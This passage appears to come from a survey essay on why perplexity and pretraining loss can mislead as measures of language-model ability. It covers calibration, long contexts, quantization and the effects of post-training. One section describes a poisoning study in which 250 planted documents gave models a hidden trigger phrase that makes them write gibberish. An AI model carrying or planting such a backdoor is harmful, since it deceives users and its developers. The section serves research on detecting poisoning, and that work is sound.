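Lowering the temperature easily corrects this by pushing every probability further from 0.5. A temperature of 0.1 turns A's 0.55 into 0.88 and cuts its loss to 0.13, and lower temperatures bring its loss as close to zero as we like. No temperature brings B's loss below about 0.44. The loss therefore depends on both how well a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

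Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a Google DeepMind paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, worked out how much accuracy a model needs to justify its confidence. They assumed that a model gives its chosen option the same probability $c$ on every two-way question. If its accuracy is $a$, its loss is

$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

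A more confident model, with confidence $c'$, has the same loss if its accuracy is

$$a' = \frac{-\ln(1-c') - L}{\ln c' - \ln(1-c')}$$

The table applies this formula to two starting models, both with a confidence of 60%. One is right 50% of the time, and the other is right 90% of the time.

| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy needed to match the 50% model's loss | Accuracy needed to match the 90% model's loss |
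|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 77% |
| 80% | 65% | 76% |
| 90% | 72% | 80% |
| 99% | 85% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 92% |

A model that is right 70% of the time with 90% confidence has a higher loss than one that treats every answer as a coin toss. A model that is right only 76% of the time with 80% confidence can have the same loss as one that is right 90% of the time, if the more accurate model is unsure enough of its answers. As confidence approaches 100%, the accuracy needed to reach a given loss does too, because a single mistake made with complete certainty has an infinite loss.

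Real models' confidence varies from question to question, so Veličković and colleagues also checked how loss and accuracy are related in practice. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd or even number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between loss and accuracy across checkpoints was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits it was +0.31, so checkpoints with a higher loss tended to be slightly more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on the long strings had one of the highest losses and was also one of the most confident.

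This result comes from one small model on a task known to be hard for transformers, so it doesn't show how often choosing a language model by its loss leads to the wrong choice. It does suggest that the risk is greatest on inputs unlike the training data, where a model's confidence can stay high while it makes more mistakes.

### How a long text can hide a mistake

The paper's main theorem concerns mistakes within a single long text, where the task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a transformer correctly copies the first $N$ bits of some endless string, for every $N$, and always gives the right bit a probability at least a fixed margin above 1/2. Then, for any tolerance, however small, and every large enough $N$, there is another string of $N$ bits that the model copies wrongly, with a loss within that tolerance of its loss on the original string. If the model is completely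 certain when it copies the original string, its loss on the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof relies on a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) that a small enough change to a prompt can have only a small effect on a transformer's output. Precisely, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a fraction $\delta$ such that changing at most $\delta$ of the tokens, but not the last one, moves no output probability by more than $\varepsilon$. The same $\delta$ works for prompts of every length.

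In a string of $N > 1/\delta$ bits, a single bit is less than a fraction $\delta$ of the string. If we flip one bit, the model's probabilities barely change, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit is high, but the loss on the other $N-1$ bits is almost the same as before, and the average divides the one large loss by $N$.

For example, suppose a model gives each bit of the original string a probability of 0.999, and therefore gives the flipped bit 0.001. In a string of 1,000 bits, the flipped bit raises the average loss from 0.001 to 0.008 nats, so the wrong copy has a perplexity of only 1.008. In a string of 100,000 bits, it raises the average loss by less than 0.0001 nats. The same averaging weakens the training signal, because the longer the string, the less the mistake affects how training adjusts the parameters.

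The theorem applies to most current transformers. It requires that the numbers encoding each token's position stay within a fixed range however long the text gets, which is true of the widely used rotary encodings. It also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and copies the string without writing intermediate steps.

It doesn't specify how long the strings must be, so Veličković and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They gave it strings of up to about 1,000 zeros to copy, then changed the last zero to a one. As the strings got longer, the model's losses on the two versions converged, and it became less likely to copy the final one correctly. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

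Pasten and colleagues asked several models to continue a string of 190 zeros. Changing one randomly chosen zero to a one never changed any model's next token. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect, and changes near the beginning had almost none. The models became much more sensitive when the researchers replaced standard attention with a version that adjusts for the length of the text, so a different design may reduce the problem.

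The theorem proves that some miscopied strings exist, but not that models in use often encounter them in real text. It also compares one model's losses on two strings, rather than two models' losses on a validation set. The average hides the mistake, but the loss on the flipped bit would clearly reveal it.

### Behaviour that depends on rare tokens

The average over a large validation set hides rare behaviour, just as it hides abrupt gains in single skills. Suppose that a behaviour affects one token in a million, and that the loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, as it would if the probability of the right token fell from 0.6 to 0.004. The average loss would rise by only 0.000005 nats. Kaplan and colleagues' runs varied by 0.02 nats from seed to seed, which is 4,000 times as much. To move the average by that amount, the behaviour would have to affect one token in 250. A larger validation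 set doesn't help, because it makes the estimate of each model's loss more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

A small amount of training text can create such a behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents planted to teach the models to write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

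For the 13-billion-parameter models, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the loss on each of those tokens changed by 5 nats, the average over the training text would change by 0.000008 nats. Ordinary validation text wouldn't contain the phrase, so the loss on it could reveal the behaviour only if the planted documents also changed the model's predictions on text without the phrase.

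Perplexity did reveal the behaviour when the researchers compared text the models wrote with and without the phrase. By the end of training, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicated noticeably worse text. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar planted behaviour, in which models switched from English to German.

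### Failures in long texts

Long documents are a more everyday case in which the important tokens are rare. Most words are predictable from the sentence or paragraph around them, so a model can have low perplexity on a long text while ignoring everything further back. Developers have nonetheless often used low perplexity as evidence that a model can use long text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. Veličković and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Gelberg and colleagues in which perplexity stayed low even when the model could not access the relevant information.

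Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked for the tokens that matter to long-context performance. They first used LongEval, which tests whether a model can find a number stored in one line of a very long list. Most of the correct response repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the list. As the list got longer, perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to accuracy.

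Ordinary text doesn't come with such answers marked, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find the tokens that depend on distant context. For each token $x_i$, a strong model computes the log-probability twice, once with the full text before it and once with only the last $K$ tokens:

$$\text{gain}(x_i) = \ln p(x_i \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

A token counted as a key token if its gain was above 2, meaning that the full context made it over seven times as probable. Its probability with the full context also had to be above 0.135, which excluded tokens that are hard to predict either way. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2.

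They then measured perplexity on only the key tokens in 50 of these reports, each up to 32,000 tokens long, with $K$ set to 4,096. The table shows how it correlated with various models' scores on three tests of long-text ability. A useful measure should have a correlation close to −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | Perplexity on key tokens |
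|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

Ordinary perplexity did not predict these scores, although both columns come from the same models and the same text. The problem was therefore the averaging, not the use of probabilities. Suppose 5% of tokens depend on distant context, and one model's loss on them is 1 nat higher than another's. This adds only 0.05 nats to its average loss, and a slight advantage on the other 95% would cancel it.

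Fang and colleagues also used a related method in training, giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. They trained Llama-2 7B further on long texts in three set-ups. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 46% instead of 24% in one set-up, 42% instead of 26% in another, and 16% instead of 14% in the third. The gain varied a lot, but this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that these tokens matter for long-text ability.

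The choice of key tokens has to suit the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested two versions of this measure on short texts, with $K$ set to 64 and 256. Both were less informative than ordinary perplexity, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The paper suggests that a correction for long context helps little when the text is short.

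### Compressed models whose answers change

Averages can also stay the same while many individual predictions change, if the improvements and losses cancel out. This happens when developers compress a finished model by storing its numbers with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted the answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression, which they called "flips". The table shows some of their results.

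| Model and test | Bits | Accuracy before and after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B chat, MMLU | 4 | 63.2%, 62.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 13B chat, MMLU | 4 | 53.5%, 53.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 8 | 54.6%, 54.3% | 14.3% |
| Cohere's Command R+, GSM8K | 8 | 69.5%, 69.5% | 12.4% |

Flips can be rare. One 8-bit method caused them on at most 1.4% of MMLU questions in the five chat models the researchers tested.

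The gains and losses nearly balance, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change more often, because the model usually scores them only slightly higher than the alternatives. In the 4-bit Llama-2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones did. About half of the wrong answers that changed became right, more than the third expected by chance with three other options. Of all answers, 3.2% went from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right.

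Dutta and colleagues argue that the same cancellation affects perplexity. They compared each token's log-probability in Wikipedia text before and after compressing a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The changes were roughly symmetric around zero, so the average hardly moved even though individual tokens became much more or less probable.

They also added random noise to a model's log-probabilities. The reported perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. This test exaggerates the problem because the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them would raise the loss. By my calculation from the reported figures, rescaling would have raised perplexity to about 7.0 even with the mildest noise, which left 58.2% of tokens correctly predicted.

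Heavier compression does raise perplexity. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 11.66 before compression, 11.67 or 11.68 at 8 bits, between 12.74 and 13.32 at 4 bits, and 31.14 at 3 bits.

To detect changes that cancel out in the average, Dutta and colleagues recommend also reporting the KL divergence between the original model and the compressed one. If the original gives token $x$ a probability of $p(x)$ and the compressed model gives it $q(x)$, the divergence at that position is

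$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and compressed models' next-token distributions is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so changes at different positions can't cancel. "Accuracy Is Not All You Need" reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between this divergence and the number of flips (answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse) across the models and compression methods it tested on MMLU.

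KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express the difference in a formula. If compression changes the outcome on $V$ of $N$ questions, and a share $f$ of those changes are improvements, then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

If 60 of 1,000 answers change between right and wrong, the score stays the same when half the changes are improvements and falls by 1.2 percentage points when 40% are. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence tracked how many answers changed but was only weakly related to the share of changes that were improvements.

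Across 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, higher perplexity went with lower average benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.68 and −0.87 respectively. Among the lightly compressed versions, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.25, neither statistically significant, and KL divergence predicted scores no better.

This contrast arises partly because the researchers defined "lightly compressed" by a cutoff below which KL divergence no longer correlated significantly with the scores. Versions that all score about the same are also hard to rank by any measure. A test on individual programming problems avoids this difficulty. For each problem that only one of two compressed versions solved, the researchers picked the version with the lower KL divergence on that problem. In five such comparisons, this method picked the right version 42% to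 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

A model can change some of its answers without losing an ability. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) found that an 8-bit copy of a small Qwen model changed 5.0% of its multiple-choice answers, while accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 49.5%. A model that gets half its answers wrong is often close to guessing, so a tiny change in its probabilities can change its guess.

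Longer answers give some evidence that quantization does real damage. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations out of ten, and Llama-2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.06 with 8-bit quantization and to 7.02 with 4-bit. But the 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 with 4-bit quantization, which they attributed to noise in the grading.

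## What does pretraining loss say about a model after post-training?

Pretraining loss indicates how good a starting point a model is for post-training, but not how much post-training will improve it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3's scores are higher by about as much as the best models typically gain in a year or more, mainly because o3 learned to reason in writing before answering.

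### Why the loss leaves out post-training

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so it doesn't reflect any later training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led the model's own attempts to a right answer. Measuring the loss again after post-training wouldn't capture that improvement, because loss on ordinary text measures how well a model predicts what people wrote. A model that has learned to answer like an assistant may predict web pages worse than its base model did.

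Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 = 408". To give "408" a high probability, a model has to work out the product in a single step after reading the equals sign. A reasoning model can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. It may get nearly every such problem right this way without becoming any better at predicting "408" in the original text.

Tools can also extend what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss. For example, a model that can run a short program can multiply numbers of any length. Letting a model write more reasoning before it answers can raise its scores too, without changing its parameters.

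### GPT-4o and o3

Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares pretraining loss with the abilities of finished models. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The table uses figures from a Chinese news report on his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
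|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses aren't on a common scale, so we can compare losses only within each company. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. On the original index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months later, scores 150. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore very large.

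The internal version seems close to the original. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7, almost the same as Anthropic's figure, and o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Anthropic's 149 for o3 is slightly above that interval, but the difference is small compared with the 22-point gap.

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking these two models by loss puts them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. This fits the idea that a lower loss helps when post-training is similar, but one pair of models can't establish it.

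The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training produced the gain. According to OpenAI, o3 had ten times as much compute as its predecessor for reinforcement learning, and ten times as much for reasoning while answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes the same point about the whole industry, where heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months. It also found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores, and that their scores then rose two to three times faster than those of other models.

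The gain may also be smaller outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of its four measures, including the ECI, and all three concentrate on those two fields, which suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check the answers. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

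### How fast models improve at a fixed perplexity

Pairs like GPT-4o and o3 are striking, but there are few of them. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Vladimir Ivanov, 2026) estimates the size of the effect across many models. It uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, because anyone can measure the perplexity of their base models.

The sample was every reasoning model with an ECI score and a published base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the available hardware. That left 19 models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the base models' log-perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than anything the models had trained on, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit a linear formula:

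$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The constant $c$ is the number of points that models gain per year when the perplexity of their base models stays the same. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. If the base models of two models have the same perplexity but one model came out 18 months later, the formula gives the newer one about 10 more points.

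Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%, so about half the pace of progress would remain if base models stopped improving. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models.

The choice of text made little difference to the estimate. This matters because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and critics had objected that newer models look better on code partly because developers now train on more of it. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the error bars in every variation Ivanov tried.

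The 52% can't be attributed to post-training alone, because the constant $c$ includes everything that improved over time without lowering perplexity on these texts, which could include better pretraining data. The ratio also compares two different kinds of trend, because 6.9 is an average over all 19 models and 13.3 describes only the record-setters. And if newer models mostly have lower perplexity too, it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of perplexity with only 19 models.

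Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, especially if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve them. Companies would then put more money and talent into both, which could speed up progress but also exhaust the easy improvements sooner.

OpenAI's history suggests that the share varies a lot over time. From o1 to o3, the score rose by 4.4 points on Epoch AI's scale in four months at almost the same loss, much faster than 6.9 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. That may be a slight overstatement, because better pretraining data could have helped with other tasks without lowering the loss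 on OpenAI's code.

Since then the balance seems to have shifted towards pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR. 机器之心 reports that the analysis found no comparable acceleration in the ECI, so a given drop in loss doesn't reliably raise the ECI by a fixed number of points.

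### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Developers would like to forecast the gains from reinforcement learning the way they forecast pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning a model has no fixed text to predict, so they need a different quantity. The natural choice is the average reward. For problems with checkable answers, this is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$:

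$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues also tried power laws, the usual choice for pretraining loss, but the S-shaped curve gave much more stable fits. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and in their runs it rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off.

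The table applies the formula to two invented training recipes that both start at 30% and have $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 30% to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

| GPU-hours | Recipe with a 50% ceiling | Recipe with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 36% |
| 4,000 | 46% | 45% |
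| 16,000 | 49% | 54% |
| 64,000 | 50% | 58% |

A developer who stopped both runs at 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the worse recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that some real methods also led at small compute budgets and fell behind at larger ones. Developers fit the curve to estimate the ceiling before doing the full run.

The experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. Some choices changed the ceiling, such as using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, which raised it from 52% to 61%. Others, such as the order of the problems or a penalty for long answers, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

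Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate much less far than forecasts of pretraining loss. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to two or three times the compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Khatri and colleagues also predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, with the same model and training problems, so a developer can't use the curve to predict how a different base model would respond. Their forecasts were close only for recipes that trained stably, and with some of the design choices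 they tested, training became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME 2024, a separate mathematics competition, improved steadily with compute, but this is weak evidence about other subjects. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning, where training was noisier.

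That paper compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the range used for fitting, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation on average, and many developers can't afford to train long enough to see the curve level off. But the formulas disagree at higher compute. In the table above, the second recipe's pass rates at 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours are 36%, 45% and 54%, which fit the simpler formula exactly. At 256,000 GPU-hours, that formula predicts 72%, while the S-shaped curve gives 60%. Estimates of the irreducible loss in pretraining have the same weakness, because they also depend on which formula is used to extrapolate beyond the measured range.

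### Why a better base model still helps

Pretraining loss can still matter for finished models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, a lower loss should make a model better after post-training, even when the benefit doesn't show beforehand.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested a version of this idea with fine-tuning in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They suspected that benchmarks rank models inconsistently because some developers happen to have trained on text resembling a particular test. To remove this advantage, they fine-tuned every model on the same training questions from a benchmark before testing it on the remaining questions.

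They did this for 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on each of 24 benchmarks. For each pair of model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

Kendall's tau measures how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average, ignoring ties. With fine-tuning, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

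The change was greatest on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, where average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 ranked around 50th of the 61 models on this test, just below a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Afterwards it ranked around 14th and the Pythia model 58th. Qwen1.5 evidently had the ability to do well but hadn't learned to answer in the form the test required.

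Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that perplexity was a poor guide to how different model families ranked on benchmarks when the models were tested without further training. After fine-tuning, the rankings by perplexity and by benchmark score aligned well. For base models, even perplexity measured before fine-tuning predicted benchmark scores after it, which means that base-model loss contains information about performance that shows up only after further training.

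A single underlying factor also accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, and 93% within one model family. Differences in preparation may therefore explain much of what separates benchmarks in ordinary testing. The researchers use a model's "potential" to mean what remains once those differences are removed.

This seems to conflict with the finding that over-training or weak weight decay can lower a model's loss and still make it worse after fine-tuning. The results probably differ because those experiments compared similar models, whereas the largest model here has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Perplexity can rank models well across such a wide range of sizes and still put two similar models in the wrong order.

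The choice of benchmarks probably also helped. The researchers left out six on which fine-tuning went wrong, for example because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining tests are multiple choice, and only NQ-Open and GSM8K require a model to write its own answer. Fine-tuning on example answers is also much simpler than the reinforcement learning behind o3.

In Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the larger mixture-of-experts model reached a considerably higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model. This is some evidence that pretraining loss still matters after post-training, since larger models usually have a lower loss, but the experiments didn't test whether the lower loss caused the higher ceiling.

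If post-training kept getting more out of the same pretraining, models with a given amount of pretraining compute would score higher every year. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), using about 7,000 models and checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the best models reach at each level of pretraining compute, then checked whether later models stayed within that boundary. On four benchmarks the boundary held, and the share of later models within it differed from the expected share by less than 2%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, which matches Epoch AI's observation that recent gains are concentrated in tasks where a program can check the answers. But the boundaries are based on compute rather than loss, so better pretraining methods could also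 have contributed to the rise.

Researchers disagree about how much further post-training can take today's base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that these models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If Pachocki is right about where the intelligence comes from, gains from post-training should eventually run out unless base models improve. Khatri and colleagues' curves level off, but the level they reach changed with the post-training recipe, so a plateau under one recipe doesn't show how far a better one could take the same base model.

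## Which methods forecast benchmark scores better than loss does?

Several methods have forecast benchmark scores better than loss on general text did, at least in their developers' own tests. Most use a signal closer to the task, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answers, its scores on easier tests, or its accuracy when it gets a hint. They also require more than a loss curve. Depending on the method, a forecaster needs small models that already beat chance, worked solutions to the problems, or the first part of the training run being forecast.

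### Loss on the correct answers as a middle step

Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's loss on web text from its compute, then used that loss to predict its average error across benchmarks. Other researchers keep the two steps but replace the loss on web text with the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, so that the forecast depends on the task.

Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained small models at budgets of $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ operations and picked the best model size at each budget. Meta used these models to fit a straight line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers in ARC Challenge. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, adding its older Llama 2 models because they had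 used more compute than the small runs.

The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the final model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. But one good result on one benchmark could be partly luck. The method also assumes that the second curve is the same for both generations of Llama, which had different training data and tokenizers.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the two steps on more tasks. Their target models were heavily over-trained, so they predicted the loss from parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ separately, with a formula of the Chinchilla type:

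$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc} = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the correct answers. As it falls, accuracy rises from $b$, which is close to chance, towards $a+b$. $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and $k$ (a negative number) sets the steepness.

"Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders" uses two formulas to forecast accuracy. The first predicts a model's loss on a task from its size and amount of training data, and the second predicts accuracy from that loss. The paper fits both formulas to a "ladder" of small models that took about 1% as much compute to train as the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens, respectively. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points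 of their actual accuracy. The errors were larger on tasks whose scores fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next.

It is less clear that this success came from using loss on the correct answers. When Bhagia and colleagues used loss on C4 web text as the intermediate step instead, the error was higher on five of eight tasks, but the average error was lower because larger reductions on the other tasks outweighed those increases.

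### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

A two-step forecast can go wrong at either step, and the second step can magnify an error in the first. Suppose accuracy rises by 0.75 points for every 0.01-nat fall in loss. If the loss forecast is off by 0.05 nats, the accuracy forecast will be off by 3.75 points, even if the curve relating loss to accuracy is perfect.

For this reason, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, an Apple paper, leave out the loss. They relate accuracy $Q$ directly to training compute $C$:

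$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

OpenAI had used the same idea to forecast GPT-4's programming ability. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. If that factor is one half, the accuracy $Q$ rises to its square root each time, so a model family might go from 0.8% to 9%, 30%, 55%, 74% and 86%. The gains are small at first, largest in the middle and small again near the top.

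The formula starts from zero, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescale multiple-choice scores to make guessing count as 0% and a perfect score as 100%. For example, if guessing gives 25%, a score of 40% becomes $(40-25)/(100-25)$, or 20%.

They ran 130 training experiments with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K.

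The table compares the direct law with two versions of the two-step method on the same data. $R^2$ is the share of variation that a formula explains among the runs used to fit it.

| Method | Average error on larger runs, as a share of the true score | $R^2$ on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 2.0% | 0.99 |
| Two steps, with a straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% | 0.94 |
| Two steps, with an S-shaped curve | 6.4% | 0.97 |

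The comparison probably covers mainly the easier benchmarks, because the direct law's relative error averages 4.7% across all twelve benchmarks but 1.9% on the six multiple-choice tests.

Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors for the two-step method's poor results, citing cases where it fitted the small runs better than a direct formula but still extrapolated worse. On average, though, it fitted the small runs worse, as the last column shows, so their formulas for the two steps may have been part of the problem. The choice of loss seems not to matter much, since loss on general text, the log-probability of the answer and the Brier score all predicted accuracy about equally well.

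Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, that a single-step formula did worse than a two-step one. They extrapolated to around 100 times the compute, with over 350 training tokens per parameter, whereas Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to less than seven times the compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. A simple curve through the accuracies may be enough for a short extrapolation, but in a long one many of the small models score near chance, and their losses contain information that their scores don't.

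Krajewski and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fitting the law only to runs that beat chance by at least 5 points. They therefore can't fit it when no runs meet that threshold. For instance, models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

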